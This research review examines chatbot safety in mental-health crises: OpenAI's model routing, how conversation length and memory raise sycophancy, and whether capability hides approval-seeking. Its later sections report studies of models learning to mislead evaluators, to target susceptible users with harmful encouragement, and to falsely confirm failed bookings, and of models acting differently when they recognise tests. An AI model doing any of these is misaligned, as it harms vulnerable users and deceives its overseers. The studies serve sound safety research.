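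For people using GPT-4o, the router changed both the model generation and the amount of reasoning. Clinicians rejected fewer replies from the October GPT-5 Instant than from GPT-4o, so moving to a newer model might have helped these users even without extra reasoning.

### From reasoning models back to Instant

Turley was responding to subscribers who complained on Reddit that ChatGPT was silently overriding their choice of model when a topic became emotional or legally complex, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025).

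Companies can tell users when they switch them to another model. When safeguards move a conversation from Claude Opus 5 to a less capable model, Anthropic shows the user a notice and labels the reply with the model that produced it. Its help page discusses cybersecurity requests, where it is easier to be open about the switch than with someone in distress.

On 3 October OpenAI stopped using the reasoning model for most of these conversations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updated GPT-5 Instant performed "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions and could answer faster. OpenAI would therefore send users who showed signs of acute distress to Instant if they were using GPT-5 Auto, which picks a model automatically, or any non-reasoning model.

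Instant scored far better than Thinking on mental health and emotional reliance, but it did worse on self-harm intent, where it failed 10.7% of the time compared with 4.1% for Thinking. That gap is uncertain, because OpenAI had given the same version of Instant a better score on self-harm intent a few weeks earlier.

Routing still had a purpose after October, because it moved people in distress from older models to the updated one. OpenAI listed this among its safeguards on 27 October, but did not count rerouted conversations separately when it estimated that undesired replies had fallen by 65 to 80%. In November it said it might still need to route conversations to "specific safer models" if GPT-5.1 did badly in real use.

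In December OpenAI stopped switching users on its Free and Go plans to reasoning models automatically. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it wanted to maximise choice, since these users could still select Thinking themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money. Storyboard18 reported that the change also ended the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle them.

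However, OpenAI said most of those conversations had been going to Instant since October, so the December change probably made little difference to people in crisis. OpenAI's December tests also broadly supported its confidence in the new model, with GPT-5.2 Instant doing better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on mental health but slightly worse on self-harm.

The need for routing shrank further in February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a single model for both quick answers and deeper reasoning (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Until then, users usually had to switch models to get more reasoning.

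ChatGPT still did some automatic routing in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Instant no longer moves Plus and Pro users to a higher thinking level when a request is complex or when they ask it to think harder, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI doesn't specify there what triggers the switch, which model takes over, or whether the same applies to free users. The switch may therefore add reasoning, change the model, or do both.

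### How routing can fail

A router can only help users whose distress it detects. Suppose the everyday model fails in 20 of 100 crisis conversations, and the safer model would prevent half of those failures. If the router detects 60 of the conversations, and failures are equally common in the ones it detects and the ones it misses, 12 of the 20 failures would be in detected conversations. Sending those conversations to the safer model would prevent six failures and leave 14.

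In practice, the router and the everyday model may well miss the same distressed users. Both can classify a request for a dog-rehoming checklist as harmless, for example. If only six of the 20 failures occur in conversations the router detects, routing prevents three of those six, and 17 of the 20 remain.

A more sensitive detector would catch more of these people but also raise more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its own measurements and compares it to screening for a rare disease. It estimates that 50 in every 100,000 messages are suicidal. At that rate, a hypothetical detector that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other messages would raise about 545 alarms, about one in twelve of them genuine. A stricter detector might catch 30 and wrongly flag 50. More than a third of its alarms would be genuine, but it would miss 20 suicidal messages instead of five.

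*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published set of tests by one user, lex-au, suggests how a false alarm might arise. When lex-au asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply, the selected model answered. When lex-au added "That's amazing" and addressed the chatbot by a pet name, the request went to gpt-5-chat-safety. lex-au concluded that the affectionate wording had triggered the switch, but a single pair of messages is weak evidence for that. OpenAI also might not have considered the switch a mistake, because affection towards a chatbot can be a sign of emotional reliance.

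Switching models can also change the chatbot's tone when a user is most vulnerable. Someone who has confided in a warm, familiar chatbot may get one formal reply about helplines before the usual tone returns, and may feel rejected. A man who believes that strangers are tampering with his messages could see an unexplained change in tone as proof. Labeling the switch would be more honest, but it would also tell him that software had flagged him as unwell. Using one model at every reasoning level should make the change less jarring, and OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT in August 2026 partly to keep the tone consistent.

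Users who dislike the switching may leave for a less cautious product. The complaints of September 2025 don't show how many did, but even a small number could cancel out the benefit. For example, if routing cut the failure rate across 1,000 crisis conversations from 10% to 5%, failures would fall from 100 to 50. If 100 of those conversations instead moved to a product that fails 60% of the time, the total would rise to 105 (45 in ChatGPT and 60 elsewhere).

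### A trial to separate detection from reasoning

A chatbot can get better at detecting users in danger without getting more time to reason about its reply, and vice versa. For example, the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 carry earlier warning signs into later conversations, which improves detection even if the model spends no more time reasoning.

OpenAI's existing record can't separate the effect of the reasoning model from the effects of other changes. In October 2025, OpenAI kept the detector but dropped the reasoning model for most users. It still reported far fewer bad replies, but it had retrained Instant at the same time, which could account for the improvement.

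A randomized trial could test this better, particularly now that one ChatGPT model can run at several reasoning levels. When the detector flagged a conversation, software would randomly assign the rest of it to low or high reasoning. It would also randomly assign whether the model gets a note that the user may be in danger. Clinicians who didn't know the assignments would then read the conversations and count those with a crisis failure. The assignments should stay the same for the rest of the conversation, because each reply affects what the user writes next.

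The results might look like this:

| | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 10% | 9% |
| Note about possible danger | 6% | 5% |

In this hypothetical case, the note prevents four failures in every 100 conversations and the extra reasoning prevents one. If the bottom right figure were 1%, reasoning would help mainly when the model had been told about the danger.

The note might also have no effect because the model can't use it without guidance on how to respond. Goel and colleagues found that a response protocol made replies safer, but labels describing the danger did not do so on their own. The trial should therefore also randomly vary whether the model receives written guidance, which would make eight groups instead of four.

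This design covers only people the detector has already found. To measure the value of finding more people in distress, OpenAI would need to randomly assign other conversations to the current detector or a better one, and respond to every alarm in the same way. Clinicians would also have to look for cases that both detectors missed. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thinking, so clinicians would need to read extra conversations flagged by a broad screen for warning signs, then weight the results to match ordinary traffic.

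ChatGPT has enough users for the main trial. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 8% with 80% probability would take about 3,200 conversations at each reasoning level, or 6,400 in all. The same 6,400 would be enough to test the note and the guidance, since each would appear in half of them. Clinicians' reading time would limit the trial more than the number of conversations. Using only flagged conversations, where bad replies should be more common, would also help narrow the wide error bars that OpenAI gets in its live trials of new models.

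Ethics would be a harder constraint. If ChatGPT's current safety switch already adds reasoning, the low-reasoning group would get less protection than users get today. Before involving real people, OpenAI could run the experiment on simulated users and drop any treatment that did clearly worse.

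## Do the gains hold in long conversations and with memory?

OpenAI's newer models seem to keep much of their advantage in long conversations, but a long history still made GPT-5.4 worse at discouraging self-harm and more prone to delusional behaviour. Memory makes many models more sycophantic, although OpenAI reports that a narrow form of it helps ChatGPT detect danger.

### Why length matters

A model's earlier replies influence its next one, so a chatbot that has already agreed that strangers might be sending a user signals will tend to keep agreeing. A chatbot that answers safely at first may therefore still answer unsafely later in a long conversation.

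Long conversations would be riskier even if the model never drifted in this way. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten replies and 63% over a hundred. If the first failure instead raised the chance to 20% for every later reply, a hundred replies would contain about eight failures on average rather than one. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, so they would show only the beginning of either effect.

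OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later the company said that the updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That figure alone can't show whether length still weakened the safeguards, because it doesn't compare the same requests in short and long conversations.

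Newer models can also take in far more text at once. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that some context windows now exceed a million tokens (word fragments), enough for several long novels. Later replies can therefore draw on more of the conversation, including both the user's early warning signs and the chatbot's early mistakes.

### The same messages with a longer history

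Moore and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by adding earlier messages from the same conversations to the excerpts in DelusionEval. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with the short history and in 41.1% of its replies to the same kinds of user messages with 350 extra messages of history.

That is a large loss, but GPT-5.4 still did better than the older GPT-4o. It discouraged self-harm in 58.9% of replies with the extra messages, while GPT-4o did so in 30.0% without them. The team ran the experiment with extra messages only on GPT-5.4, so the gap at equal length could be wider or narrower.

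The two failure rates don't come from exactly the same samples. For the second, the researchers dropped any stretch that didn't have 350 earlier messages, so that figure rests on fewer and longer conversations. Only six people had supplied the self-harm stretches to begin with. The researchers also plotted results from a constant set of stretches for delusional behaviour and discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. Both rates count every reply in a stretch, including some to messages that may not have called for discouragement, so 41.1% is not a rate of crisis failures.

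A longer history contains more bad replies from the original chatbot, and GPT-5.4 might simply have imitated them. To separate imitation from length, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression to each group of behaviours:

chance of the behaviour = constant + a × (extra messages ÷ 100) + b × (share of earlier replies showing it ÷ 10%)

The number *a* is the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies with the same behaviour stays fixed. Suppose one chat history is 100 messages longer than another, and the original chatbot endorsed a delusion in 40% of its replies in both. If GPT-5.4 endorses delusions more often after the longer history, the difference counts as an effect of length.

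Each 100 extra messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Conversation length had no detectable effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. Imitation of the same behaviour earlier in the conversation therefore doesn't explain the whole change, so preventing a chatbot's first bad reply might not be enough to keep it safe.

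The control is incomplete, however. The user's messages accumulate too, and the regression doesn't measure how disturbed those messages are. The chatbot's earlier replies can also establish a character or tone without showing the behaviour the researchers counted.

Longer conversations don't make every model riskier. In the 116-turn test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o became riskier as it was given more of the transcript, while GPT-5.2 became safer.

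### Thirty days of growing delusion

A long conversation gives a model more evidence that something is wrong. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* measured how soon 15 models acted on that evidence. The researchers scripted 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man who was sleeping badly, and sent one a day to each model. On day 1 he asks whether companies or governments might be tracking his data. By day 10 he wonders whether coordinated efforts are targeting people like him, and by day 13 he also suspects his friends, coworkers and family. The chatbot becomes part of his delusion too.

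Four trained psychology students rated how each reply treated the man's state. The lowest rating meant the model took his ideas at face value, and the highest meant it had settled on treating them as a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model advised him to limit or stop his chatbot use.

They describe four trajectories:

- **Premature medicalisation.** Claude Haiku 4.5 introduced a clinical explanation on day 3, when the man had lain awake thinking about being watched. It told him to step away from the chatbot before it had done much to inform him or help him test his fears.
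- **Recognition without safeguarding.** Both GPT-5.1 models came to see the problem but never advised him to step away.
- **Delayed and unstable recognition.** Six models, including GPT-4o, first introduced a clinical explanation after day 20.
- **Delusion co-construction.** Four models never introduced one, and became more deeply involved in his ideas as he deteriorated.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both recognised the problem within a week and soon advised him to step away, so they fit none of these.

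The table shows the day each model reached each point. "Steady" means the first of at least three days in a row at the highest rating.

| Model | Trajectory | First recognition | Steady recognition | First advice to step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Delayed | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | No safeguarding | 7 | 21 | never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | No safeguarding | 14 | 24 | never |
| Claude Opus 3 | Delayed | 26 | never | never |
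| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Delayed | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Co-construction | never | never | never |
| Claude Opus 4 | Delayed | 24 | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Delayed | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Premature | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Co-construction | never | never | never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Delayed | 26 | never | 29 |
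| DeepSeek-V3 | Co-construction | never | never | never |

The newest model in each line recognised the problem sooner than its predecessors, but progress was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised it, while the older Haiku 3.5 did on day 22. Anthropic's big improvement came with the 4.5 generation. OpenAI's improvement was smaller than it looks in the first column of days. GPT-5.1 Instant first raised the possibility 15 days before GPT-4o did, but it began to recognise the problem consistently only four days earlier. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the difference was one day.

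It is debatable whether the GPT-5.1 models failed by staying in the conversation. The researchers argue that a chatbot undermines its own warning if it identifies a delusion and then continues to act as the man's trusted companion. But withdrawing is also risky, and they fault Haiku 4.5 for leaving too soon. Claude Opus 4.5 may offer the best compromise, since it gave emotional support and also advised the man to step away on 23 of the 30 days. The student raters agreed poorly about emotional support, so that part of the comparison is tentative.

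The study ran each model through the script only once, and the man's messages were the same whatever the model said. A real person might have stopped writing on day 3, or calmed down. His messages also became more alarming as the conversation went on, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of severity. It shows how quickly a model responds to mounting evidence, while DelusionEval's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of length.

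### Memory and agreement

Memory extends the same problem across conversations. Chatbots commonly store facts about a user as short text notes and add them to the context window when a new conversation begins. Suppose a man once told a chatbot that he needs only three hours of sleep. Weeks later he asks how much sleep adults need, and it tells him that some exceptional people thrive on three. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy. In ordinary sycophancy the chatbot usually defers to an opinion in the user's current message, but here it defers to an old opinion that the new question may not mention.

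Jain and colleagues measured the effect with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a study chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile drawn from that conversation.

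| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the full conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instructions given with the profile matter more than the facts in it, because the prompt told the model to personalise its answer. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing the prompt, without deleting what the system remembers about users. Commercial memory systems may work differently from the one tested.

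Some of the effect apparently didn't depend on information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated, computer-generated conversations, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini.

GPT-5.1 resisted both kinds of history, and a second study also found an OpenAI model less susceptible than its rivals. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 invented memories, then asked a question that called for an objective answer. The median model improperly deferred to the user's stored beliefs or traits in about 97% of the 200 cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59.0%, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5's rate (87.5%) was about the same as GPT-4o's, and Gemini 3 Pro deferred in every case.

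These percentages are a poor measure of how often memory misleads ordinary users, because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts and counted the case as a failure if any attempt was bad. Under this rule, a model that fails half of its attempts would fail 87.5% of cases if the attempts were independent. The ranking of models is more informative than the rates, and it is consistent with other evidence that newer OpenAI models have improved while some competitors have not.

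Greater capability didn't solve the problem in these tests. Larger versions of two open-weight families deferred to memories about as often as smaller ones, and reasoning made no meaningful difference in the two families that offered it. Gemini 3 Pro was among the best at using relevant memories, failing only 4% of those cases, but it couldn't tell when a stored belief shouldn't affect its answer.

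Showing the model fewer memories reduces sycophancy but also makes it more likely to miss helpful information. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by including only memories that closely resembled the user's question. At the strictest setting, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories properly 97% of the time, up from 20%. In a crisis, the missing information might include the user's suicide attempt last year.

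### Carrying warning signs forward

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes a separate form of memory called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, if a note records that a man has said his family would be better off without him, ChatGPT has a reason to ask how he is before it writes a checklist for rehoming his dog.

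OpenAI tested the summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant with difficult cases in which the danger was spread across several conversations. It reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It had also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single long conversation, where safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

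OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. If the increase is relative, as in these examples, the earlier version responded safely in at most two thirds of the long self-harm conversations, because a higher starting rate would put the new one above 100%. In that case, nine months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards weakened in long exchanges, ChatGPT was still failing at least a third of these deliberately hard cases before the update.

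The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent request in a later conversation as a sign of danger. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make everyday chats worse, but it is less reassuring about the small group of people whose notes are wrong.

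Outside researchers found evidence that memory increases agreement in chatbots from several companies, but they tested everyday advice and invented user profiles rather than crises. The evidence that memory improves detection of crises comes from one company's internal tests of a tool designed for that purpose. Neither set of tests shows what happens when ordinary memory and safety summaries are both active. Researchers could test this directly by running the same simulated users through several conversations with each feature on or off, then counting missed dangers and endorsed delusions in all four groups.

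The two kinds of memory are least likely to balance each other when a user has delusions. OpenAI says its work on the summaries focuses on self-harm and harm to others, and doesn't mention psychosis or mania. If a man in a manic episode tells ChatGPT about an invention he believes will change the world, ChatGPT may bring it up again the next week from ordinary memory, with no safety summary to record that he had stopped sleeping.

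## Does greater skill make approval-seeking rarer or harder to see?

Falling failure rates could mean that newer chatbots seek approval less, or that they seek it in ways that raters and automated judges no longer notice. The argument for the second possibility runs like this:

1. Post-training rewards replies that raters approve of.
2. Raters sometimes approve of replies that harm them.
3. A more capable model is better at finding such replies.
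4. Penalties for sycophancy remove only the flattery that raters or judges notice.
5. Measured sycophancy can therefore fall while harmful validation persists.

Suppose a woman writes that her sister is watching her through the neighbours' windows. An older model might tell her that she is brilliant to have noticed. If raters mark that down, a newer model might drop the flattery but still treat the delusion as true, by saying that her fear makes sense and helping her list the evidence in a calm letter to her sister.

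### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. Suppose a rater's approval of a reply is the sum of how much it benefits the user and how pleasing it is regardless of benefit. These two quantities are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model writes several replies, and training reinforces the one the rater approves of most. A more capable model has more replies to choose from.

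The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning reply scores about 2.18 on average, with benefit and pleasingness contributing about 1.09 each. With 100 replies to choose from, each contributes about 1.77.

Greater skill therefore makes the chosen reply more pleasing, as the argument predicts, but also more beneficial. Whether a particular user gains depends on how pleasing replies affect them. If each point of pleasingness takes away half a point of benefit, the user still gains 0.54 points when the reply is chosen from 10 replies and 0.89 when it is chosen from 100. A manic user who loses two points of benefit for each point of pleasingness is worse off by 1.09 points with 10 replies and 1.77 with 100. The same training can therefore increasingly help most users while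 increasingly harming a few.

A penalty changes the picture again. Split pleasingness into equal parts of obvious flattery and subtle validation, and suppose that raters learn to give no credit for the flattery:

| Average in the chosen reply | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 100, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.05 |
| Obvious flattery | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Subtle validation | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

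A test for flattery would now find none, although subtle validation has risen slightly. Overall pleasingness has still fallen from 1.77 to 1.02, and benefit has risen. In this version, the penalty is worth having even though it doesn't catch subtle validation.

The outlook is worse if pleasingness has a heavier tail, meaning that extremely pleasing replies are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose one reply in 100 is irresistible and gets 10 extra points of approval, while all the others are equally pleasing. The standard deviation of pleasingness is still about 1. A model choosing from 10 replies picks an irresistible one about 10% of the time, and the average benefit is 1.39. A model choosing from 100 picks one 63% of the time, and the average benefit drops to 1.09, so the extra skill makes the model less useful. If pleasingness had no upper limit, further search could eventually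 reduce the benefit to that of a random reply.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested this kind of selection on a real model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user. The model gave 32 replies to each, and a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer, picked the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was bad. This counts against the idea that stronger selection always favours harmful validation, but it suggests that ordinary preference training won't remove it. The test also reveals little about rare replies, since a set of 32 would include a one-in-a-thousand reply only about 3% of the time.

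### Do people approve of replies that harm them?

Sharma, McCain and two co-authors, of Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

Users who regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them, often to partners or relatives, gave fewer thumbs up than average. Users who had apparently come to believe something false gave more than average. Ratings can reflect harm that users have noticed, but someone who believes Claude has confirmed a conspiracy against him has no reason to complain.

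In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models, because it was gradual and the users also seemed more vulnerable. They also suggest that better models prompt fewer complaints about basic errors, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

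### Learning to convince evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training teaches models to win approval they don't deserve. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards what people prefer. The team trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program.

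Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the work. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
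| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at supporting wrong answers. They invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple checks that evaluators tended to run.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found a serious flaw in the story task. The code cut each story so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The software that scored its answers had no access to the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could score well only by learning to sound convincing.

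When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The pattern did not return even when they went back to shortened stories, so the original result may also depend on the older model. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. One of the original authors told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of the design, though the paper doesn't mention this.

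The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The flaw is still informative because crisis training has a similar gap. Someone rating a reply to a suicidal user can see whether it is kind and mentions a helpline, but not how the user is a week later. The rater therefore has to judge the reply by how it sounds, much as the scoring software did.

### Targeting the few who can be swayed

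Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training on approval from users instead of paid raters. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, another model supplied their thumbs up or down, and training made the approved replies more likely. They then repeated the cycle.

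In one setting the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. The researchers designed some users to reward encouragement, and after a few rounds the model encouraged them. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. If such a model failed with every susceptible user and nobody else, a test on a representative sample would show a failure rate of 2%.

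Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved its test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting, a booking assistant that had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through stopped lying and instead talked them out of booking. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that a penalty can replace an obvious failure with a less visible one.

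Reading the therapist model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem. When prompted to reason before replying, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues designed their susceptible users to reward harm, and no real people took part. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied make such users more plausible, but they can't show how common these users are or how strongly they would affect training.

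Neither experiment tests whether more capable models are better at finding harmful replies that people approve of. Williams and colleagues saw similar harm in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but did not establish that it grew with size. The claim that more capable models are better at this has some indirect support from experiments on persuasion, since a model that persuades people better could presumably win undeserved approval more easily, but it is otherwise an extrapolation.

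### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

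OpenAI released the update because its automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

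The GPT-4o update is strong evidence that training on user approval can make a model sycophantic and that the usual tests can miss it. It is much weaker evidence that skill makes sycophancy harder to see. The update changed how GPT-4o behaved without making it far more capable, and the flattery was so obvious that OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days. A subtler version would have passed the same tests and given OpenAI a less clear reason to withdraw it.

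OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Those tests should catch another openly sycophantic update, but they may miss subtler forms of validation that OpenAI's staff and clinicians don't think to look for.

### Why the argument may fail

Skill helps a model find beneficial replies as well as pleasing ones, particularly when a user gives only indirect signs of danger. If greater skill doubles the spread of benefit in the illustration and raters notice the difference, choosing the best of 100 replies raises benefit by 4.49 and pleasingness by only 1.12, down from 1.77. The merely pleasing reply is chosen less often because a better one is available. This works only if raters recognise the better reply and the model acts on the danger it detects, which models often fail to do.

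Developers can also reward something better than immediate approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, their models improved and misled evaluators far less often. Crisis conversations have no correct answers to check against, but a developer could ask users weeks later whether a conversation had helped. This would identify people who regretted sending a message Claude had written, but probably not those who still believed a delusion. Developers would therefore also need judgements from clinicians or relatives.

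Experts can detect subtle failures. In clinician-led tests of six major models, Mpathic found the weakness with subtle risk that the argument predicts. In the *Nature Medicine* audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning behaviour peaked when simulated users wanted their extreme states glorified, sought emotional dependence or asked for help with risky actions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Testers who know that validation is most dangerous when users ask for it can include such requests in their tests. But clinicians disagree about many borderline replies, so their scores would be a noisy reward for training.

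Crude and subtle failures may also fall together. The figures from Moore and colleagues allow a rough check by comparing the two OpenAI models on the same conversation histories:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating harm | 6.7% | under 1% | over 85% |
| Delusional | 50.3% | 15.6% | 69% |
| Relationship | 36.0% | 11.1% | 69% |
| Sycophantic | 35.5% | about 21% | about 40% |

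Every kind of behaviour became rarer, so the model probably didn't just replace obvious failures with subtle ones. But the most flagrant behaviour declined most and sycophancy declined least, returning only to about the level of the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Penalising noticeable failures would produce roughly this pattern. However, the categories aren't clearly ordered from crude to subtle, and an automated judge did the scoring.

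Human graders saw a similar pattern in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton-led study of 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. The conversations started from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, psychosis, mania and pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded the replies and found about three times as much bad behaviour per turn, weighted by strength, in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. Good behaviour, such as challenging the user or calming the situation, was only slightly more common in GPT-5, which remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The graders' overall scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52), but their disagreements are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

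Hidden failures would have to be very common to cancel the improvement. If judges found that an older model reinforced delusions in 70% of conversations and a newer one in 20%, both round numbers within Transluce's ranges, the two models would be equally bad only if the judges had missed a failure in more than 60% of the newer model's apparently safe conversations. That seems unlikely, but a smaller number of missed failures could still make the improvement look larger than it is.

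### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave better because a conversation looks like a test. Simulated users often escalate more neatly than real people and pack their warning signs into fewer messages. If developers use similar conversations in post-training, a model could learn to be careful in those and less careful in others, without any intention to deceive. A more capable model would probably be better at distinguishing test conversations from real ones.

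In a hypothetical case, an older model fails in 20% of real and test crisis conversations alike. Its successor fails in 15% of real conversations. It recognises 60% of test conversations as tests and fails in 2% of those and 15% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is therefore 7.2%, so failures appear to fall by 64% when the real fall is 25%.

The crisis research offers only indirect evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. In the Princeton-led study, GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the ChatGPT app than through the API, where most testing takes place. Test recognition could explain the gap, but so could different instructions or model versions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, which doesn't fit the theory. Neither does GPT-5.6 Sol's setback on self-harm, which appeared in simulated conversations but not in live experiments.

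Using real conversations makes a test somewhat harder for a model to recognize. OpenAI has a new model rewrite the last reply in ordinary chats, which gives it few clues that it is being tested. Replaying real chat logs, as Moore and colleagues did, should also help, although a model might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

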